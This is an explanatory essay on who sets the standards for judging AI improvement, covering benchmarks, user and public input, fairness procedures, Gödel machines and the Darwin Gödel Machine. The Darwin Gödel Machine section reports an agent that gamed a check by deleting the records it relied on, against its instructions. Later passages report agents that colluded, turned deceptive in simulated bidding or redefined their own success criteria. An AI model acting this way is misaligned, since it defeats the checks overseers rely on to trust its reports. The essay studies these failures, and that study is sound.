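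Mondal and Bhardwaj collected 28 cases in which systems did well on standard measures but worked poorly in practice. For example, a widely used hospital model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had done well in internal tests, but it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients. The cases show that such failures occur in several fields, but not how often, because the researchers looked specifically for failures. Their proposal would also take longer to follow than running a benchmark, which can give a result in hours. A developer who measured people's abilities over six months might have replaced the model before the study ended.

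Even a large improvement in one part of a job may add much less to the finished work. Suppose writing code is 36% of the work of releasing a program, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, which is an increase of 180%. The time needed for a release falls to

0.64 + 0.36/2.8 = 0.77

of what it was. Programmers can then release 30% more programs in the same time, even though nothing else has become faster. A modest rise in releases is therefore compatible with a real and large improvement at coding.

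The number of releases is also a proxy. A programmer who publishes more programs has achieved something by her own standard, and her employer may consider her more productive. But if the number of people downloading the programs doesn't rise, the public may have gained little from the additional ones, though it could still benefit if the programs it already uses have improved.

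## Who should set the standard

A programming assistant can raise a firm's output while weakening its programmers' skills. If one version writes more of the code and another teaches more, the assistant's developer needs somebody's standard to decide which to release. The developer, the users, outside experts and the people affected all have some claim to set that standard.

### Who chooses now

The people who design benchmarks now set much of the standard for what counts as better. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes how benchmark scores spread. Evaluators, such as university groups and independent labs, design the tests, and model developers adjust their training in response. Most other people only receive the results. Consumers see scores on leaderboards or in the news, and rely on them because they can't directly assess many of a model's abilities.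 Regulators work from public scores, audits and incident reports, and can't see how satisfied consumers are. Funders direct money to high scorers, which gives developers another reason to train for the tests. Evaluators may have a conflict of interest if the developers they assess pay them or buy their services.

Dave and colleagues built a simulated market to explore what this arrangement could lead to. It has six developers, 51 consumer types and, by the end of a 40-round run, 13 benchmarks. Each benchmark and consumer type has its own weights for six abilities, including coding, communication and safety. On average, reasoning and coding had more weight in the benchmarks than among consumers. The benchmarks put too little weight on communication early in a run and on safety later. A developer that followed the scores therefore improved a different mix of abilities than consumers needed.

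Keeping a benchmark's questions and weights secret narrowed the gap between scores and consumer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. Secrecy makes a test harder to train for, but it doesn't by itself bring the benchmark's weights closer to what consumers want. The researchers set the consumers' weights by hand, so the mismatch is assumed and isn't evidence about real consumers. They present their results only as hypotheses to test.

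### Rules published by the developer

A developer knows its system better than anyone else, can test a change before release, and is the obvious party to blame if the change does harm. Some developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, publish the rules they want their models to follow. Outsiders can then object to the rules or point to behaviour that breaks them. For example, OpenAI's rules already prohibited sycophancy when it released the flattering GPT-4o update, so critics didn't first have to argue that flattery was a fault.

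The developer profits from the system, so it has a reason to choose rules that please paying customers and less reason to protect people who pay nothing, such as a clinic whose reminders a spam filter blocks. If the developer publishes a rule, those people can complain about it but still have no power to change it.

General rules also leave many decisions to whoever applies them. During training, people called *annotators* compare replies using the developer's principles. Suppose a patient asks about a symptom, and the principles tell the chatbot both to reduce anxiety and to give complete information. Annotators may prefer different replies depending on which principle they put first.

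*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) uses the term *alignment discretion* for the freedom annotators have when they apply abstract principles that conflict. It compares annotators to judges, who have similar freedom, and argues that annotators have too much of it and that too few people scrutinise how they use it. An annotator may only click on a reply, without giving reasons that others could reject, as a higher court can reject a judge's. The published rules can therefore show readers which principles the developer endorses, but not which one takes priority when two conflict.

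### Letting users choose

If each user can choose a standard, people who want different things don't have to agree on one. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explores this idea with data from LMArena, a website where visitors read replies from two models and vote for the one they prefer. The site combines the votes into one ranking. The paper covers 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025, and reports that about 30% of the prompts concerned software development or AI. A history teacher who consulted the ranking was therefore relying in large part on people with quite different needs.

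The order changed a lot when the researchers ranked the models separately for each type of prompt. None of Anthropic's eight Claude models was in the top 20 overall, but three were in the top five for processing and analysing data. MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall but first in maths.

Jung and colleagues then built a tool that lets people select and weight types of prompt and see how the ranking changes. Ten people with experience of AI used it to choose a model for a particular job. One, who wanted a model for teaching maths, left out topics too advanced for the students. Another ignored a model's 100% win rate on one type of prompt because it came from too few votes. A participant who had distrusted leaderboards said this one was closer to what they needed. But the study didn't test whether the models people chose did the job better.

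Letting users choose the weights also doesn't correct errors in the votes. When the prompt was just a greeting such as "hi there", voters named a winner 79% of the time, although the replies often hardly differed. On maths problems where one reply was right and the other wrong, voters preferred the correct reply only 74% of the time, according to two language models that checked the answers, so someone who gives maths all the weight will still get a ranking that partly rewards wrong answers. The researchers therefore suggest that users should also be able to choose the metric, such as correctness for maths.

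Users' choices affect people who have no say in them. An employer who can adjust a hiring model may choose the settings that save the most interview time, and applicants can't change them.

Users may also regret what they choose. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, point out that technology companies collect much of their preference data in highly addictive online environments. They quote the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who compares video recommendations to a school cafeteria that keeps refilling children's plates with sweet, fatty and salty food because children like it. A system could instead follow the wishes people endorse on reflection, but someone has to decide which wishes those are.

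### What experts see and what they leave out

Experts can notice harms that users miss. A pharmacist will recognise a dangerous dose in a chatbot's confident answer when a patient may not. But knowing the risk of a drug doesn't tell the pharmacist how much risk other people should accept. Experts also disagree with each other. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which expert moderators of a popular Reddit community disagreed about 29% of removed posts.

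The people affected by an AI system may want something different from what experts usually measure. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) asked people without AI training to assess a model that classified loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. The data covered 20 features of each applicant, such as age, job and the purpose of the loan. In individual sessions of nearly two hours, each participant chose which features to check for unfairness, which metric to use for each, and how much unfairness to accept. The table compares the answers of 26 participants with what the researchers describe as common expert practice.

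| Choice | Common expert practice | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Features checked | Age, gender and whether the applicant is a foreign worker | Six on average; at least one person chose each of 19 features |
| Metric | Often the same one for every feature | 20 of the 26 varied it between features |
| Largest acceptable gap | 10% or 20% | About 3% to 6% on average for the most popular combinations of feature and standard metric |

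Experts often use *demographic parity*, which requires the model to give the same share of each group a good rating, but none of the participants chose it. Their favourite was *counterfactual fairness*, which here means that an applicant's rating would stay the same if only the feature in question changed. Fifteen participants wanted to check for unfairness connected with the applicant's telephone, a feature experts seldom consider. One thought it was "just nonsense" for a bank to use this information at all.

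The study gives developers a reason to consult such people, but a weaker reason to adopt whatever limits they set. The participants had no loan at stake and wouldn't be affected by a stricter standard. Some of their limits were also stricter than the test could support, because it contained only 200 applicants. If the model gives good ratings to 70% of applicants in each of two groups in the long run, two samples of 100 will still differ by more than 3 percentage points more often than not, by chance. Pointing this out takes some statistical expertise, but it is a separate task from choosing the limit.

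Luo and colleagues recruited 30 people but left four out of the analysis because they thought fairness meant judging applicants by their ability to repay. Those four cared about what information the model should use, while the study was about whether the model's results were fair to particular groups. Leaving them out kept the analysis coherent, but it also shows that whoever frames the question can settle part of the standard before anyone answers.

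### When annotators disagree

Developers already let groups of people decide which answers count as correct. For example, several annotators might judge whether an online comment is toxic, and the developer treats the majority's answer as the truth. A classifier that always matches the majority then gets a perfect score, however many people disagree.

Gordon and colleagues proposed measuring how many people would agree with a classifier's decisions. They first had to separate settled differences of opinion from carelessness and passing changes of mind. If someone departs from their usual answer with probability *p*, two of their answers to the same yes-or-no question will differ with probability

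2*p*(1 − *p*).

If people contradict themselves on 18% of repeated questions, *p* is therefore 10%. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators call a comment toxic. Let *x* be the share whose settled opinion is that it is toxic. We should then expect the share who say so to be

0.9*x* + 0.1(1 − *x*),

which equals 0.6 when *x* is 0.625. Allowing for carelessness moves the split only from 60–40 to 62.5–37.5. A platform has to remove the comment or leave it up, and even the more popular decision will be wrong in the eyes of 37.5% of people.

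Gordon and colleagues applied this method to a well-known dataset of online comments. Models had reportedly scored 0.95 on ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. When the researchers counted each annotator's settled opinion separately, even a hypothetical classifier that always predicted the majority's label scored only 0.73. The correction made little difference to tasks such as recognising objects in photographs, where people mostly agree. The limit comes from disagreement between people, so although language models have improved greatly since 2021, a more capable classifier would still face it if it gave everyone the same verdict.

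A higher score can mean less than it seems to when people disagree about the right answers. Suppose people's settled opinions split 60–40 on every comment in a test, and a new version of a system matches the majority on 90% of comments instead of 80%. The share of individual opinions it matches rises only from 56% to 58%.

This measure doesn't determine whose opinion a platform should follow. If an insult offends mainly the minority it is aimed at, the majority may label it harmless. *Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) asks developers to specify which kinds of people should make up the "jury" whose labels a model predicts. This makes the choice of people explicit but leaves it to the developer. The juries that practitioners chose changed 14% of the model's classifications.

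### Asking the public

People who have to live with a system's decisions have a claim to influence them, even if they know nothing about how the system works. They may also know things that official measurements miss. Thomas and Uminsky describe English hospitals that had targets for emergency waiting times. Officially, the hospitals saw 90% of patients within four hours, but only 69% of surveyed patients said they had waited less than that.

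In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants proposed statements and voted on each other's. The researchers turned the statements with broad support across different groups of voters into a list of principles, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) compares a model trained on the public's principles with one trained on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and scored about the same on tests of language, maths, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively where the other model refused to answer.

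Public input changed the model without any measured loss of capability. But the procedure kept only statements that different groups agreed on, so it left their disagreements unresolved. The participants were all American, and researchers still had to turn their statements into principles for training the model. In 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and revised some of its published rules, but the company still decided which suggestions to accept. Consultation can also be slow and expensive.

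### Fair principles for people who disagree

Some philosophers think the standard should come from a fair procedure instead of from any one party. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that theorists shouldn't aim to identify the true moral principles for AI. They should look for fair principles that people can endorse on reflection even though their moral beliefs differ widely. Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, considers three ways to find them:

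- look for principles that people with different outlooks already share, such as basic human rights;
- ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society, an idea from John Rawls;
- combine people's actual views by voting or a similar method, although Arrow's theorem limits what any such method can do.

These methods may give different results. A majority might vote for a medical system that works slightly better for most patients and much worse for a few. People who didn't know which group they would be in might reject it. In a later essay, Gabriel argued that when certain norms of justice apply to an AI system, its designers must pay particular attention to the worst-off.

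Gabriel and Geoff Keeling develop the argument in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025). They reject two common proposals, that AI should follow human intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. Both give too little guidance when a system affects several parties. If a tenant asks a chatbot for help in a dispute, for instance, "helpful" and "harmless" don't settle how much the landlord's interests count. The argument for their alternative goes roughly like this:

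1. AI systems affect people who have different beliefs about what is valuable.
2. Whoever runs such a system must be able to justify it to those people, without assuming that one side's contested beliefs are correct.
3. Principles that come from a process that treats everyone's claims fairly can provide this justification.
4. So AI systems should follow such principles.

A critic could accept the second premise and still question the third. Someone who thinks a chatbot's answers about abortion are seriously wrong may not accept them just because a fair process produced them, and people also disagree about which processes are fair. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) that current methods don't provide the justification anyway. They say that where reasonable people disagree about morality, crowdsourcing, reinforcement learning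 from human feedback and training on written principles don't give us good enough grounds to believe a controversial output or make it politically legitimate. Gabriel and Keeling could agree, since they describe what ought to happen, not what developers now do.

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), instead tie the standard to a system's social role. We expect a doctor to meet professional standards as well as satisfy the patient. They argue that an AI system should likewise meet the standards appropriate to its role, and that all the relevant stakeholders should agree on those standards. A system that wrote a teenager's essay would be a bad tutor, even if the teenager was delighted. This approach rules out many poor standards, but it is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, which can be a tutor in one conversation and a ghostwriter in the next.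 The chatbot may be unable to tell which role the teenager wants it to play, or which one the school would accept.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, describes three ways one model could serve people with different values. The model could present the range of reasonable answers, answer from whichever perspective the user requests, or give each answer as often as people in some population would. The last option would suit a researcher simulating an opinion survey, but a user who wants advice has little use for an answer that changes at random. Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, so presenting a range is less neutral than it sounds.

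Users may not prefer balanced answers either. Jung and colleagues found 81 votes on political or historical disputes in which one reply took a side and the other gave several viewpoints. The balanced reply won 46% of the time, too close to half to show a preference.

### What a fair procedure can settle

Some disagreements don't need a vote. A trial can settle whether a friendlier tone helps students learn. If one student wants brief explanations and another wants long ones, a tutor can give each what they want.

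Other cases require a single decision, such as which musicians get a place on a playlist. A procedure can still give the losers a reason to accept the result, for example by letting them make their case and giving them a fair chance. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on Gabriel's work, uses John Broome's theory that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. Suppose two musicians want the last place and one has twice as strong a claim. Always choosing her would give the other's claim no weight. A lottery that gave her a two-thirds chance would reflect both claims, provided that people agreed how strong each one was.

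A procedure can manage a disagreement about what is right, but it can't resolve it. People who think a chatbot should never write political advertisements will still think so after losing a vote on it. The developer can keep the rule open to review, give reasons for it, or let schools and employers adopt a stricter one, but some people will still live under a rule they think is wrong.

Values can also conflict so that a system cannot satisfy both. *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2022) places privacy and explainability on opposite sides of a circle of values. An insurer might explain a refusal most clearly by showing the applicant similar customers' records, but those customers have a claim to privacy. Yurrita and colleagues want people with different standpoints to negotiate such conflicts, so that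 they aren't left to machine learning practitioners.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Baum and Steingrüber, 2025) compares procedures that defer to moral experts with procedures that let affected stakeholders decide. It concludes that neither is sufficient, and proposes combining expert judgment and public participation with safeguards that stop anyone from monopolising the decision. In the credit study, for example, statisticians could explain which limits the data can support before applicants and lenders negotiate the limits.

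Someone still has to decide who takes part. If a mail provider lets only its customers vote on a spam filter, a clinic that sends them reminders has no vote. The customers can't fairly vote on whether to include the clinic, because the clinic would have no say in that vote either. The provider could let outsiders challenge the list of participants, but someone other than the provider and its customers would have to hear the challenge.

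## Systems that judge their own improvement

A mail provider can consult people before it installs a new filter, but a system that rewrites itself as it runs has to decide without them whether to keep each change. It needs an *acceptance test*, which a changed version must pass before it replaces the old one. Any acceptance test applies a standard, so the designers of a self-improving system must choose its first standard.

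### Rewriting only on proof

The strictest acceptance test is a mathematical proof. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical computer that can rewrite any part of its own program, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose self-referential formulas inspired the design.

The machine's initial program has one part that acts in the world, for instance by steering a robot, and another that searches for proofs. It also contains axioms, which are the statements its proofs start from. They describe the machine's hardware, its own code, what its designers know about the environment, and a *utility function*, which gives each situation a number for how good it is. Schmidhuber's main example of a utility function is the machine's expected total reward from now until the end of its life.

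The proof searcher produces candidate programs and looks for a proof that

*u*(switch to the candidate now) > *u*(carry on as before),

where *u* is the utility function. When it finds one, the machine runs the candidate, which may replace any of the code, including the proof searcher.

The value of carrying on with the present program includes whatever the machine would discover later. Suppose that switching to a candidate now would bring a total reward of 108, but the present program would soon find another that brings 120. Carrying on is then worth 120, so the machine can't prove that it should switch now. Schmidhuber concluded that, if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine makes is *globally optimal*, meaning better than waiting for any alternative the search might find.

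"Optimal" here is relative to the utility function. Schmidhuber mentions a machine with a life of 100 years that spends 10 of them building faster hardware. Suppose it would earn 1 unit of reward a year on its old hardware, nothing while building, and 1.2 units a year afterwards. Building would then bring 90 × 1.2 = 108 units over its life instead of 100. If there is a 5% chance that the project fails and the machine earns nothing, the expected total is 102.6, so a machine that maximises expected reward should still build. Schmidhuber also allows a machine that maximises its worst-case reward. That machine should not build, because its worst case would fall from 100 units to 0.

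The best rewrite can make the machine less intelligent. If the highest reward comes from repeating one simple action as fast as possible, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. This is an improvement by the machine's own standard, but not for someone who wanted a good problem solver.

The machine can adopt only the improvements it can prove. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine would also run out of time and memory. A worse problem in practice is that the effect of a change often depends on details that no one can write down as axioms. For example, a new testing tool might help one programming system and hinder another.

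### Benchmark scores in place of proof

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tests changes to itself by experiment instead of proving that they are improvements. The system consists of programming agents, each a language model plus the code that gives it tools and instructions. The agents rewrite this code but do not change the language model.

In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent studies records of its own attempts at benchmark problems, proposes a new feature, and writes it into its own code. The resulting agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Its benchmark score affects how often the system picks it in later rounds.

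After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20.0% for the original. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best.

A stricter acceptance test might have prevented some of this progress. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, so a system that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded them. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides its search by a score for a whole *clade*, meaning an agent and its descendants. By that standard, an agent that solves fewer problems than another can still be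 the better one to build on.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the gains held when the language model or the benchmark changed. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the language model, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench problems and the best one solved 59.5%. The agent developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, twice the original agent's share. The agent developed on Polyglot gained less on SWE-bench, solving 24.5% compared with the original's 20.0%.

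The scores used during the search somewhat overstated the improvement. The best Polyglot agent solved 38.0% of the 50 problems used to choose it but 30.7% of the full benchmark, while the original agent solved about 14% of both. Some of the best agent's lead on the 50 problems was probably luck, as with the mail filter chosen from 500 by a customer survey.

In another run, the researchers wanted to stop the language model from claiming to have used tools it hadn't. An automatic check scored each agent from 0 to 2. One agent partly solved the problem and scored 1.67. Another scored a perfect 2 without solving it, by removing the records the check relied on, which its instructions forbade. This is an example of Goodhart's law in an acceptance test. Such cheating was more common when agents could see the checking code.

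The system could not change its benchmarks or its method of choosing agents. Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent that scores higher on programming problems will also be better at rewriting itself, because rewriting itself is also a programming task. They still describe benchmark gains as "necessary but insufficient" evidence of progress in AI more generally.

### When the standard changes too

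Suppose a system can revise its standard for judging improvement as well as its code. It starts with standard 1, which weights accuracy at 0.8 and speed at 0.2. Standard 2 weights them equally.

| | Accuracy | Speed | Score by standard 1 | Score by standard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 80 | 40 | 72 | 60 |
| Version 2 | 78 | 60 | 74.4 | 69 |
| Version 3 | 65 | 80 | 68 | 72.5 |

Version 1 uses standard 1. By that standard it scores 72 and version 2 scores 74.4, so it accepts version 2. Version 2 then adopts standard 2, by which it scores 69 and version 3 scores 72.5, so it accepts version 3. Each new version passed the test in use at the time, but version 3 is worse than version 1 by standard 1.

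The choice of weights matters more for the second update than for the first. If accuracy has weight *w* and speed has weight 1 − *w*, version 2 beats version 1 whenever *w* is below about 0.91, so people with quite different priorities could agree that the first update was an improvement. Version 3 beats version 2 only if *w* is below about 0.61, and beats version 1 only if *w* is below about 0.73.

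*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which a system's skills and grading rules developed together. When researchers removed the fixed reference points for grading, one measure of report quality gave a pass in almost every case. A separate score for the system's skills improved, so a real gain and a useless measure can appear in the same run. In another study, a model's reviews of code became more favourable as the code got worse.

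### Should the old standard or the new one judge?

A Gödel machine uses the old standard, since it may replace its utility function only if it can prove that the replacement is better according to the existing one. In the example, adopting equal weights led to version 3, which scores 68 by standard 1, while keeping version 2 would have kept the score at 74.4. A Gödel machine that could foresee this would have kept standard 1.

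That rule prevents gradual drift, but it also preserves mistakes. Suppose the designers guessed the weight of 0.8 and later learn that users check every answer anyway and mainly want answers quickly. Version 3 may then be the best of the three, but it will never rank first under standard 1. The designers could have avoided this by making the utility function refer to what users want, so that the machine could learn the weights. But they would then have needed a definition of what users want that was precise enough for a proof.

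Judging a change by the new standard has the opposite problem: a system that can write its own standard can justify any change, for instance by giving all the weight to whatever the change improved. Meeting the new standard is evidence of improvement only if there is a reason to adopt that standard apart from the result it produces. The system could require a new version to meet both standards, which would admit version 2 and exclude version 3. But it would then still reject any good change that the old standard wrongly rules out.

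People's values change too, and we don't usually think their old values should override their new ones, though it matters how they came to hold the new ones. Suppose a woman of 25 cares mostly about her income, and at 45 she takes a job with lower pay and shorter hours because she now cares more about free time. By her earlier standard, her working life has become worse. Most of us would judge it by her present values, especially if years of long hours had taught her what she was missing. We would be less confident if a drug or a cult had changed her values, because she might then approve of the change whatever it did to her.

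The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a harder case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian with socialist ideals expects to inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away and that can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her never to consent, even if he later begs her to. If he changes his mind, she has to choose between the young man's standard and the older man's. Bringing in an outside judge takes the choice of standard away from the person whose standard has changed, but the judge still has to make that choice.

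The woman with the new job has a special claim to judge her own life, but an AI system that works for other people has no such claim, because changing its standard doesn't change what they need. If version 2 reads medical scans and adopts equal weights, accuracy still matters just as much to patients. So an outside standard is the best basis for judging the system, and people with the authority to revise that standard can correct its mistakes. Pu and colleagues likewise say that a system aligned with human goals can accept authorised changes to what people require of it, but not "a unilateral redefinition of success by the improver".

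People who change the standard should also rescore earlier versions. Pu and colleagues point out that this makes the scores comparable, although someone still has to check that the new criteria are valid. In the example, an announcement that the score rose from 69 to 72.5 would be true, but readers would need the whole table to see how much accuracy the system had lost.

### How Anthropic measures Claude's part in its research

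AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI takes no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where AI "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

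Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and no measured area had reached AL5. Anthropic based the index on internal records, such as Slack messages, and used its own models to rate them.

The standard here is how little human direction the work needs. A higher figure doesn't by itself mean the research is better or faster, or that the next model will be more useful. The figure also depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose a company counts every task equally, and Claude leads 10 of its 100 tasks. If Claude then takes on 40 minor tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, its share rises to 50 of 140, or 36%, though it has taken over none of the work people were already doing.

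Using Claude models as raters is practical when there are too many records for people to read. But a model may overestimate the contribution of a similar model, and if Anthropic changes raters between two measurements, the standard may change too. Anthropic could check for these problems by having the same model rate the records from both measurements and by asking people to rate a sample.

Another Anthropic test is whether AI has produced a sustained twofold acceleration in AI progress. This test compares the actual pace of progress with what it would have been without AI's help. Nobody can observe the pace without AI, so the company has to estimate it. It also has to choose a measure of progress.

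The index and the acceleration test can give very different impressions. Suppose the 26% were a share of working time, and that this work now took no time. If everything else took as long as before, research would be about 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, the other 74% would also have to go about 1.5 times as fast. But an AI that led none of the work could still double the pace if it made every researcher twice as fast.

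METR's outside review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, questions part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace its entry-level researchers. Models had already reached the top of most of the tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer show much. Anthropic also cited a staff survey, but METR (2026) objected to its sample size and framing, and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR added that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. Anthropic's conclusion may still be true, but the company needed better evidence for it.

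Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its employees. The evaluators could rate the same records independently.

### Gains for one participant that cost others

Pu and colleagues build their definition of *recursive self-improvement* on Mitchell's definition of learning. A recursively self-improving system learns from experience, revises how it learns, and revises how it makes those revisions, all aimed at lasting gains in task performance. The choice of performance measure is as open as it was for the checkers program, so a system can count as improving itself even if its gains harm people.

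Their survey includes examples with several AI agents. In some coordination games, agents copied behaviour that brought them rewards, and collusion spread even though it worked against the outcome intended for the group. In a simulated bidding market, agents that evolved to bid better tended to become deceptive. A bidder that wins more by deceiving its rivals has improved by its own standard but left them worse off.

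Groups of users can also lose out without any deception. Pu and colleagues describe a simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues in which people stopped using a system that served them badly. When the system minimised its average error over 500 rounds, its accuracy for the minority group fell, and so did that group's share of the users.

Average accuracy can even rise because users leave. Suppose a speech recogniser is 90% accurate for 800 users and 70% accurate for 200, so its average is 86%. If 10% of the first group and 30% of the second stop using it, 720 and 140 users remain. The average is now 86.7%, although the recogniser hasn't changed. Pu and colleagues recommend testing on a fixed population as well as on current users, which would show that the recogniser hadn't improved.

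They also set out what evidence different claims of improvement need:

- To show that one change was an improvement, developers should compare the system before and after it on tests declared in advance, and report results for each affected group as well as the average.
- To show that the improvement lasts, they should check that later versions keep the change, use it and still benefit from it.
- To show that a system has become better at improving itself, they should start the old and new methods of improvement from the same version, with the same total resources, and judge the results by the same independent tests.

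Equal resources matter because a method can look better just by making more attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of finding a good change, 10 attempts have a 40% chance of finding at least one, and 30 attempts have a 79% chance. In a partial version of this comparison, Zhang and colleagues had the Darwin Gödel Machine's original agent make all the changes instead of letting improved agents make them, and the gains soon levelled off. This suggests that the improved agents had also become better at improving agents, at least when improvement is measured by solving programming problems.

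The tests also have to be sensitive enough to detect what changed. In one study in the survey, a coding agent's ordinary tests rejected only 25.3% of revisions that altered its behaviour. Tests designed to catch such revisions rejected 59.9%, and wrongly rejected 4.0% of revisions that left behaviour the same. A test that measures only programming can't detect a loss to a group of users. Pu and colleagues found that studies of systems that revise and reuse their own methods of improvement focus more on gains in capability than on whether the system still stays within its constraints and responds to human correction.
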